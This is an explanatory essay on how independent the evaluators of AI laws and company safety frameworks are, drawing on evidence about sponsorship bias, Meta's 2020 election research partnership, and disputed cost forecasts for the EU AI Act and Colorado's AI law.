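# Who evaluates AI safety rules and company safety frameworks, and how independent they are

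## What independence means, and how a study's sponsor can shift its result

Governments write rules for companies that build artificial intelligence, such as the European Union's AI Act, and anyone bound by such a rule is a regulated party. Many of these companies have also published safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A safety framework states which dangers a company tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. An effect study estimates what a rule costs or achieves, either before or after the rule takes effect. For a safety framework, people outside the company ask whether the company follows it and whether following it makes the models safer. An evaluator is an outside body that tests a company's models or examines its safety practices. An auditor has a narrower job and checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard.

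Nearly everyone with the money or data to evaluate AI safety rules and company frameworks has a stake in the result. A company that opposes a rule gains from a high estimate of its cost and a low estimate of its benefit. Some companies want rules, however, and a large firm that can handle the paperwork may welcome an obligation that its smaller rivals cannot meet. Companies also want evaluations of their own safety frameworks to find that the promises are good and that they keep them. An agency that drafted a rule looks better if the rule turns out to be inexpensive and effective, and its budget may depend on that. Before the rule exists, the agency has a reason to find that the harm is large. A government that has chosen to rely on voluntary frameworks has a reason to hope they hold up, since otherwise it must legislate. A study that is independent of companies may therefore still be influenced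 by the ministry that ordered it, though this worry rests mainly on incentives because most of the measured evidence concerns industry sponsors.

### Five kinds of independence

"Independent" is therefore an incomplete word until somebody adds of whom, and in what respect. Five respects matter for the cases here:

- Who pays. A sponsor can decline to fund the next study, and the researcher knows it.
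- Who chooses the evaluator. Where the company under audit picks its own auditor, a strict auditor loses business even if nobody ever asks for leniency.
- Who holds the data. Researchers who see only what a company extracts for them depend on that company, whoever pays their salaries. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to internal systems, are one attempt to loosen this dependence.
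- Who controls publication. Editorial control is the final say over what a report concludes and how it is worded. A redaction right is narrower: it lets the company take stated kinds of information out before publication.
- What personal ties exist. An evaluator may own shares in the company, may have worked there, or may hope to.

An evaluation can have one of these and lack another. Suppose that a government agency picks and pays a university group to check whether a company keeps to its safety framework. Nobody in the group has ever worked for the company, and the group may publish whatever it likes. The company supplies the records of its safety tests, but only the final run for each model, so the group never learns how many earlier runs failed. It has four kinds of independence from the company and lacks the one on which the answer depends. (From the agency, which chose it and pays it,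 the group has rather less.)

Readers of AI evaluations seldom get enough information to judge how independent the evaluators were. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed the circumstances of the evaluation. The average score for disclosing how the evaluators were selected and paid was 0.15, and 17 of the 20 reports scored zero on this. The scores measure only disclosure, so a zero is not evidence of a bad evaluation. Many of the reports also came from the AI companies themselves, so readers can guess who paid. But reports from outside bodies such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Britain's AI Security Institute also scored zero.

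### How an honest-looking study can tilt

A sponsor can get a favorable result without fraud. Every study involves choices on which competent researchers disagree, and a sponsor that influences those choices can push for the defensible option that suits it each time. In a hypothetical example, a rule requires AI companies to report safety incidents to a regulator. In the year before the rule takes effect, 100 incidents occur and the companies report 30% of them. In the year after, 80 occur and the companies report 75%.

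| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that companies report | 30 | 60 | up 100% |
| All incidents | 100 | 80 | down 20% |
| Incidents that nobody reports | 70 | 20 | down 71% |
| Share of incidents reported | 30% | 75% | up 45 points |

Reports double while the total number of incidents falls by a fifth. Every row is true, and whether the rule looks like a failure or a success depends only on which outcome is chosen. The choice may not be deliberate, because the number of reports is the only figure anyone can simply look up. To learn the total, someone has to find the incidents that companies did not report.

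Sponsors can influence a study even earlier, by choosing its question. A trade association could commission a careful estimate of what the reporting forms cost each company without ever asking about incidents. Sponsors in other industries have steered research in this way. Fabbri and colleagues, whose work appears in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, found that 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% with highly processed food. The individual projects may still have been sound.

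A study's result also depends on its baseline, which is what would have happened without the rule. Suppose incidents fell from 100 to 80 in the year after a rule took effect. If they were already falling by 10 a year, the right comparison is 90 against 80, and the rule caused half of the drop. If the use of AI doubled that year and would have doubled the incidents too, the comparison is 200 against 80, and the rule prevented 60% of them. Nobody can observe the year without the rule, so the data cannot show which comparison is right. Cost estimates need a baseline as well, and the dispute over the cost of the EU AI Act was partly about how much of the required work companies would have done anyway. In drug trials, the equivalent is the treatment that the control group receives. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded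 trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the same company's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug, so they could not show that a competitor's drug works better.

The period a study covers matters because companies buy software and hire staff in the first months, while safer designs may take years to reach users. A study that stops after six months therefore counts most of the cost and little of the benefit.

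A sponsor who hopes for a finding of "no effect" can also get one by keeping the study small, which is harder to notice. If incidents occur independently of one another, a yearly count near 100 varies by about 10 through chance alone, roughly the square root of the count. The difference between 100 and 80 then has a standard error of √(100 + 80), or about 13.4, so the fall of 20 is 1.5 standard errors. Researchers usually require 1.96 before they call an effect statistically significant. The rise in reports from 30 to 60 has a standard error of about 9.5, so it is 3.2 standard errors. A researcher who follows the textbook would therefore report a significant rise in reports and no significant fall in incidents, even after counting every incident. If the study pooled ten similar countries, the fall from 1,000 to 800 would be 4.7 standard errors and count as significant.

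The wording of a headline can also distort a result. "No significant fall" becomes "the rule had no effect", or the doubling of reports becomes a doubling of incidents, sometimes in a press release that the researchers never saw. The sponsor may also be able to decide whether anything is published at all. It could commission ten small studies and release only the two most favourable, without a false statement in either. One defence is to require researchers to write down their outcomes and methods in a protocol before they start, though *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also points to drug trials whose published reports departed from the protocol.

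### Evidence from drug and device trials

Sponsorship bias is the systematic tendency of a study's results or conclusions to favour whoever paid for it. Medicine has the best measurements of this bias. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can sort drug trials by funder and compare them because the trials are numerous and similar, and most authors declare who funded them.

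In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review for Cochrane, the organisation that assembles medical evidence for doctors. The review included 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Where possible, the reviewers pooled the comparisons into a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with a favourable result divided by the same share among the other studies.

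For results on whether the product worked, the ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). If 50 in 100 of the other studies favoured the product, that ratio would mean that about 64 in 100 of the sponsored ones did. For authors' overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. On harmful side effects, they had only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to support any claim.

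They then checked whether the standard measures of bias could explain the difference. Medical reviewers grade a trial's risk of bias by checking whether the researchers allocated patients at random, concealed the allocation, kept track of patients to the end, reported the outcomes they had promised, and kept patients and doctors blind to who received what. Sponsored studies did no worse on any of these, and did better on blinding. Yet their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias which the standard assessments cannot explain. We would expect this if much of the bias comes from the choices described above, because reviewers can use the checklist to judge how well researchers carried out a trial, but it tells them much less about whether the researchers picked the right rival drug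 or the right question.

One possible explanation is that sponsors back better products. A company drops its weak candidates early and pays for a large trial only when small ones have gone well, so its trials should succeed more often even if everyone involved is scrupulous. The pooled ratios cannot rule this out. Comparisons in which the product stays the same are a better test. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* makes one using reviews of existing research on artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry reached favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. All the reviews covered the same class of drinks, so the selection of better products cannot explain the difference. Again, the sponsored reviews scored about the same as the others for risk of bias.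 But the industry sponsored only four reviews, and the confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to 127, so the example supports the direction of the effect but gives almost no information about its size.

A second comparison includes only trials of products that a company thought worth backing. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Public funders may join trials where the answer is less certain, which could contribute to this difference. Better products probably account for part of the gap in the Cochrane review, but they do not explain why some studies draw conclusions that their own results don't support.

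### Industry ties in social media research

Readers could allow for all of this if authors stated the sponsor's role, but many do not. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) with another drug. Authors disclosed industry funding in 95 of these trials, but disclosed the sponsor's role in only 20 of the 95. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper.

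Research on social media is closer to AI evaluation, because some of the same companies are involved and they alone hold most of the data. In the preprint *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They checked whether any of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or written papers with their employees within each journal's disclosure period (three to five years). They found such a tie for 49% of the articles, but a tie was apparent from the article itself, including the acknowledgements, in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

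Only 21% of the authors had any company ties, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. Of the papers with an academic editor, 35% had an editor with a recent tie, and the journals disclosed none of these ties. Counting authors, editors and reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about four papers in five involved at least one person with a tie.

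That last figure is uncertain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who let the journals print their names. The definition of a tie is also broad. An article counts if just one of its many authors once wrote a paper with a Google employee, even if the article is about Twitter. But the count leaves out shares, consulting and unannounced gifts. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Complete separation is hard to achieve in this field. According to its disclosure statement, two of the preprint's four authors attended conferences where Google or Meta paid for the participants' accommodation.

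The preprint compares how common industry ties are across topics, but it does not test whether ties go with friendlier findings. Articles on why people share misinformation had more ties than average, and articles on the dynamics of the platforms had fewer. This resembles the food industry's preference for research on exercise, which also directs attention to the user's conduct and away from the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether company support changes what scientists study or goes to scientists who were already studying those topics. The difference is large for an individual scientist's reputation, but it hardly matters to a legislator who reads the literature as a whole, because the mix of evidence is skewed either way.

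### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed with a group of outside academics to study how the two platforms affected people during that year's US presidential election. The collaboration had unusually strong safeguards for this field and an official observer. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics chose the questions and designs, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Meta could refuse a design only on legal or privacy grounds or because it was infeasible, and it could not censor findings. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence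 throughout".

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's rapporteur and spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but did not consider the project a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission". He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that they never held the raw data on individual users, though they could check code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. They could test features that Facebook already had, but Meta would not let them devise new ones. The academics also came from a circle that had worked with the company before, so a critic could call them pre-vetted.

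A subtler problem was that the academics did not know everything they could ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but would probably volunteer nothing further. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta declined. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have done something with network data, because another paper in the project was using a different kind. Wagner told Hendrix that he could not say whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

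Wagner also reported that Meta's researchers recommended finishing first the experiments they thought least likely to show large effects. These were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to place in a leading journal, so the recommendation may have had an innocent reason. As a result, the first four of 17 planned papers, published in July 2023, led to a run of headlines suggesting that Facebook was not the problem. The academics had the final say over the papers but could not control how Meta described them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization, and both Wagner and *Science* objected that he had gone beyond the findings. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Meta asked *Science* to add a question mark to "Wired to Split", the title of its package on the research, and that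 the journal replied that it considered its presentation fair.

A year later, researchers disputed the baseline used in one of the four papers. Guess and colleagues had moved randomly selected Facebook users to a reverse-chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the ordinary algorithm, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the algorithm was not the ordinary one for much of that time. During the experiment, Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. In a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy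 outlets fell by around 24% in a period that began on election day, 3 November, and overlapped with 50 of the experiment's 90 days.

If we crudely assume that the whole 24% applied throughout the experiment, the unaltered algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by about 22% instead of 41%. Bagchi and colleagues claim only that the changes may explain a considerable portion of the difference. They point out that the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently and that the periods do not line up exactly. The baseline may also have changed more than once. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the 63 measures from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson had helped to write. Meta withdrew several of these twelve at the end of November or in early December, while the experiment was still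 running.

Meta replied that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Wagner recalled that the company had announced the changes in public but that the project's researchers had not discussed them widely. The original authors stood by their conclusions. They said they had made their comparison with the feed Facebook used at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different ranking system might give a different result. That is a fair description of the experiment, but it fits less well with the paper's more widely repeated conclusion that "social media algorithms" in general may not be the root cause of growing polarization.

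The wider argument about the partnership has continued. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, denied that such research gives industry partners control over how variables are coded, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. Their critics answered, in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers produce findings that others cannot replicate. Outsiders cannot easily settle the narrower dispute about the feed. Meta gave the complete list of break-glass measures, with their dates, to a committee of the House of Representatives, which has not published it. Facebook had also made no updates since 2022 to the dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used for their check.

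## Forecasts of what AI laws would cost: the EU AI Act and Colorado

Unlike Meta's election studies, which measured past events, forecasts of what a law will cost are made before there is anything to measure. Economists have to assume how many companies the law will cover, how much work it will require of each, and how much of that work the companies would have done anyway. They then multiply these figures, so changing any one of them changes the total.

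### How 17% became €31 billion

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It had ordered a study to support its impact assessment from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. They estimated that complying with the proposed rules would cost up to 17% of what a company spends on an AI system.

Later that year the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies and which Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Benjamin Mueller, who wrote the Center's report, expected the cost to pass €10 billion a year by 2025 and European investment in AI to fall by a fifth. He took the 17% figure from the CEPS study, which he cited as the Commission's own impact assessment. News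 outlets soon ran headlines warning of a $36 billion cost to Europe's economy.

In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that Mueller had misused its 17% figure. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets into a university, and CEPS had assumed that these make up 10% of all AI systems. But Mueller seemed to have multiplied the 17% by the highest available estimate of total AI investment in Europe.

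We can check this by working backwards from his figures. If €31 billion is 17% of the investment, the investment is about €182 billion. Ten per cent of that is €18.2 billion, and 17% of €18.2 billion is €3.1 billion. The table repeats the calculation for the other shares proposed during the dispute.

| Share of AI investment that bears the cost | Who proposed the share | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
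| 100% | Implied by Mueller's total | €31bn |
| 35% | Mueller, as the share of the economy exposed | €10.9bn |
| 15% | The Commission, as its upper limit | €4.7bn |
| 10% | CEPS | €3.1bn |
| 5% | The Commission, as its lower limit | €1.6bn |

Mueller defended his figure by adding up the sectors in which the Act lists high-risk uses, among them education, finance, health and IT. He told Tech Monitor that these sectors make up about 35% of the European economy and that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary. He added that the Act's definitions were vague and that regulators could lengthen the high-risk list later. But even 35% would cut his total by about two-thirds. That figure also counts whole sectors, while the Act regulates particular uses within them. In education, as CEPS pointed out, the proposal covered systems that assess students or determine their access to education, but not other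 software. However, companies in finance and IT probably spend more on AI than companies elsewhere, so a sector's share of the economy may understate its share of AI investment.

CEPS is right about the multiplication, because a rate for high-risk systems does not apply to all systems. It is much less clear whether 10% was the correct share. CEPS conceded that researchers could challenge both that assumption and its estimates of compliance costs, and that the final Act could cost more or less than the proposal. It defended the 10% by noting that the Commission also expected between 5% and 15%, but this is weak support because the Commission had ordered the study and wanted the law.

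The other objection was that the full 17% applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements already. Most companies test whether their software is accurate because customers would not buy it otherwise. CEPS therefore deducted the work that companies would do anyway, which is common practice in such assessments and would lower the €3.1 billion further. Mueller replied that if companies do these things anyway, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission responded that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to the good will of companies.

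Both have a point, and counting costs and benefits company by company reconciles them. The Act will cost careful companies little and bring their customers little benefit. Careless companies will pay more, but they also account for most of the public benefit. Forecasters can therefore legitimately make the deduction from costs, but they must also make it from benefits.

Mueller's claim about small firms was better supported. A provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how it designs, tests and monitors its product. CEPS had estimated that setting one up from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000 and that maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. Mueller wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for a single product, apparently adding the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance. The Commission called this a "truly exceptional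 case". It said that the figure came from an expert on medical devices who was thinking of companies with 100 employees, and that most companies in such fields already have a quality management system.

Mueller countered that if established companies already have the system and newcomers don't, the cost falls on the newcomers and protects the established companies from competition. He suggested that the Commission reimburse companies for the expense if it believed they would have none. CEPS agreed that these are "relevant costs, especially for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises), but noted that a company pays to set up the system only once and can use it for later products. A total for the whole economy, whether €3 billion or €31 billion, doesn't show how the cost differs between established companies and newcomers.

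### Colorado's 40,000 jobs

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law, Senate Bill 24-205. It covered AI that helps make "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether they get a job, a mortgage or medical treatment. Businesses using such systems would have had to manage the risk of discrimination, assess each system every year, tell people that AI was involved, and let them appeal.

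Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025), in *Unintended Costs*, forecast that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with roughly 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less economic output in 2030. They wrote the study for the Common Sense Institute. Business and community leaders founded the institute, which describes itself as non-partisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise". Its profile in the study doesn't mention donors or a client for the work.

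The forecast comes from REMI, a commercial computer model of a regional economy. The user enters an increase in the cost of doing business in certain industries. In the model, companies in those industries then raise their prices and lose sales to competitors in other states. They employ fewer people, which reduces spending in local shops, so businesses that the law does not cover lose sales too. REMI can calculate these knock-on effects in great detail, but it cannot estimate how much the law raises costs to begin with.

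Young and colleagues assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. Using REMI, they estimated that this would lead to the loss of about 40,000 jobs. They say they chose 1% because it was conservative, because they had little data, and "to demonstrate that even a minimal cost burden" on these sectors could do significant economic harm. They did not base it on a count of forms, hours or salaries. Their last reason is an odd one for choosing an input, since it names the result that the exercise should produce. The estimate is a forecast of what the law would do only if the law raises costs by 1%, though it is reasonable to ask what would happen if costs rose by that much.

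The estimate of employers' compliance costs had a slightly firmer basis. Almost every employer would have to comply when it used AI to hire, promote or dismiss people. Young and colleagues took what companies spend on human resources technology, assumed the law would raise it by 5% to 10%, and estimated a direct cost of $49.7 million to $99.4 million across the state. They called the true figure unknown. When they entered the upper figure into REMI, the model projected a loss in 2030 of 1,480 jobs and $171 million of GDP.

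If a dollar of cost does about the same damage in both runs, the 1% represents something like $2.5 billion a year. The forecast of 40,000 jobs is 27 times the 1,480, and the GDP loss of just over $4 billion is about 24 times the $171 million. Checking AI in lending and medicine may well be more expensive than checking it in recruitment, but the report doesn't list what companies would spend the $2.5 billion on.

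Young and colleagues also modelled the companies that develop AI, where the choice of assumption matters even more. They started from a study by the economists Jia, Jin and Wagman of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The study found that after the law took effect, the weekly number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by at least 17% compared with the US, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

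| What Young and colleagues assumed | Jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 17% | 328 |
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 39.6% | 764 |
| The technology sector's contribution to growth falls by 40% | 30,359 |
| HR technology costs rise by 10% | 1,480 |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | about 40,000 |

The estimates of 764 and 30,359 jobs rest on the same evidence. For the higher estimate, Young and colleagues applied the fall of about 40% in the size of venture deals to the growth of Colorado's whole technology sector, most of which does not depend on venture capital. Jia, Jin and Wagman, who studied a European privacy law, had not found such an effect on a whole technology sector. The report's key findings include the 30,359 figure, preceded by "as high as", but omit the 328 and 764 figures. They also list $8.9 billion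 of lost personal income, but the body of the report gives that amount as lost business sales and puts lost personal income at $4.1 billion.

The report counts almost no benefits. Young and colleagues write that they mostly leave out the effects on consumers, "although surely residents also will bear costs". The law was meant to prevent people from losing a job or a home because of a discriminatory algorithm. Studying only costs is acceptable if the researchers disclose it, as these do, but their results then cannot show that the state would be worse off with the law.

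### From an assumption to a national projection

Crenshaw and Richards (2025) extended the forecast to the whole country for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby financed by its member companies. They reported that the US economy could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030 because of laws like Colorado's. They also used REMI, but with a 1% fall in productivity as the input, and wrote that the Common Sense Institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity in Colorado resulting from the law".

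The 1% fall was an assumption that the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, made to estimate what AI regulation might cost that state. Young and colleagues reported the Florida estimate in a survey of other people's work, noted that it rested solely on this assumption, and then showed what would follow "if this were to occur across Colorado". The Chamber presented this hypothetical illustration as a projection and scaled it up to the nation.

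In the productivity run, modeled employment rises at first because less productive firms need more workers for the same output. It falls only later, as business moves to other states, so the number of jobs lost depends a good deal on which year an author picks.

Crenshaw and Richards used their figures to argue that Congress should replace the state laws with a single federal standard. Another industry body campaigning for this is the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. It calculated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to CFO Dive, $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from AI making the economy more productive, so nearly the whole sum depends on how much growth the state laws would otherwise prevent.

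The Colorado forecast can never be compared with the outcome, because the 2024 law will never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explain. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about seven weeks before the original law was due to start. The new law has lighter duties and concentrates on transparency and consumers' rights. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the several years of negotiation that led to the replacement, between people who wanted more consumer protection and people who feared the cost. Fear of the cost clearly mattered, but this is not evidence that the figure of 40,000 jobs changed anyone's vote.

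### Do governments guess too low?

Critics of regulation suspect governments of underestimating its costs, and Mueller accused the Commission of doing so greatly with the AI Act. The calculations behind one government cost estimate, from California, are published. The state planned rules under its privacy law that would require businesses to assess the risks of how they handle personal data, and to let consumers opt out when software makes significant decisions about them. It commissioned the estimate from economists at the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and at California State University.

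The economists asked people in industry how long a risk assessment would take and estimated 120 hours in the first year. At an average wage of $56.40 an hour, this comes to $6,768 per business. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, or $21,874 to $32,810. They based those programming hours on their "own understanding" of the rules and on what industry experts had told them about other parts of the package.

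The economists also did not know how many businesses the rules would reach. They calculated the cost for a quarter, half and all of the 52,326 businesses the privacy law applies to, and averaged the results. That gave first-year costs of $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions. The total depended on these coverage figures, which were round guesses like the 10% in Brussels.

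Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, argued that these estimates were too low. He wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that depends on private donations. One convincing criticism is that the economists assumed employees would do all the work, when many small firms would have to hire consultants, whose hourly rate he put at $148. His preferred estimate is less convincing because it assumes that all 52,326 businesses comply with every rule, although the rules on automated decisions bind only businesses that use software for such decisions. Mueller made a similar choice, but Rinehart's matters less because it raises the official average by about 70% rather than tenfold.

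His ten-year totals also seem to be about ten times too high, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. From the official figures, he derives a present value of $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions. But the official figures he quotes for risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which add up to between $486 million and $765 million over ten years, even without discounting. For automated decisions, the figures are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, which add up to between $2.0 billion and $3.1 billion. With his discount rate of 2%, the sums are almost exactly a tenth of his totals. His higher estimates appear to have the same error.

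Rinehart then asked three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to estimate the hours as a compliance officer would. For the first year of risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours against the official 120, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. For automated decisions, Claude and Grok were again well above the official range, but ChatGPT's 80 to 300 hours were mostly within or below it. For later years, all three chatbots gave higher estimates than the economists did. Rinehart saw signs of "a systematic underestimation" by officials, although he called all the estimates heroic. The chatbots' estimates were not based on observing any company at work, and the three learned from much the same text, so their agreement about the later years adds little evidence.

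He also cites a 2018 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The office reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. These errors show carelessness, but not a consistent tendency to estimate too high or too low.

The GDPR is better evidence for the critics. When the Commission proposed the law, it forecast that the European economy would save €2.3 billion a year because companies would deal with one set of rules instead of many. Mueller, in *A New Study Lays Bare the Cost of the GDPR*, contrasted this forecast with the work of three Oxford economists, who found that profits fell by an average of 8.1% at businesses exposed to the law. Profits fell by 12.5% at small IT firms and 4.6% at large ones. Some of the lost profit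 may have come from uses of personal data that the law meant to stop, rather than from compliance costs. Still, a forecast of savings is hard to reconcile with a fall in profits of this size.

### How past forecasts turned out

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares official cost forecasts with actual costs for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only three.

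The details come from the article's earlier working paper, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), which covered 25 rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate fell within the forecast's stated margin of error or within 25% of the forecast. They used only government agencies' forecasts because they expected companies to overstate costs for strategic reasons. A 1980 study by the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett had compared cost forecasts by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and industry, and found that both tended to be too high, industry's by somewhat more.

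The agencies' forecasts were too high for several reasons. Companies found cheaper ways to comply once they had to. In 1986, for example, nobody could manufacture the coolant HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American cars had it in their air conditioners, which made it cheaper to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agencies also relaxed many rules at the last minute without lowering the cost estimate. Some deliberately estimated the highest plausible cost, because a court might strike down a rule whose cost they had understated. Finally, companies complain when a forecast is too low, so the agency corrects it, but hardly anyone complains when a forecast is too high.

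A rule can also cost less in total than forecast because it achieves less than expected. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited emissions from coke ovens in 1976, industry spent far less than the agency had forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed. By this measure, EPA's forecasts were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. OSHA's were too high for three, too low for two and accurate for three. Much of the apparent overestimation of total costs came from overestimating what the rules would accomplish.

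Harrington and colleagues concluded that the record did not support the suspicion that agencies understate costs out of self-interest. EPA, which had a stake in the question, paid for part of the project, and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post there. The finding that agencies overstate costs helped EPA answer that suspicion, but the agency probably did not welcome the finding that its rules often did less than it had promised.

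Selection is a more serious problem. Researchers could include only rules that somebody had gone back to study. Eight of the 25 used economic incentives such as tradable pollution permits, which are rare and gave companies the most freedom to find cheaper ways to comply. The count of 14 overestimates against three underestimates also doesn't prove that the forecasters were biased. If a rule has a two-thirds chance of costing $50 million and a one-third chance of costing $200 million, its average expected cost is $100 million. An agency that always forecasts that average for such rules will be too high twice as often as it is too low.

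Later work found a weaker bias. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2017), Morgenstern made 34 new comparisons and reported a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. Most of the old rules dealt with equipment and chemicals, for which engineers can find substitutes, while much of the cost of an AI law is staff time for assessments and paperwork. Harrington and colleagues also counted only direct costs, which leaves out forgone investment, the loss that Mueller and the Common Sense Institute fear most. Still, the record on direct costs does not justify automatically raising an official estimate, and it gives some reason to ask whether companies will comply.

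### Managers and investors

University researchers have tried to observe how companies react to AI rules instead of forecasting it from assumptions. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment from August 2019 with 1,245 managers at American health care, transport and retail companies with at least 50 employees. All the managers read a short text about AI in business, and for randomly chosen groups the text described some form of regulation. They then said in how many of their business processes they would adopt AI during the following year.

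The average answer was 3.4 processes. Managers who had read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a general AI bill then before Congress, named 0.55 fewer, a drop of about 16%. Reading about rules from the agency that already supervised the manager's industry had no significant effect. These results favour the critics of broad AI laws and suggest that the kind of law matters.

Another group of managers read only that existing law, such as the law on negligence and on discrimination in hiring, already applies to AI. Their plans shrank at least as much as those of the managers who had read about the new bill. But existing law applied to everybody in the experiment, including the managers who had read nothing about it. So at least part of the effect that Lee and colleagues measured comes from reminding managers of legal risk, and the added effect of a new law might be smaller than the 16%.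 The managers' planned budgets for AI did not fall significantly. Within those budgets, they moved money towards strategy and away from training staff and buying software, and they attached more importance to safety. The experiment measured only stated intentions, in a survey that took the managers about seven minutes.

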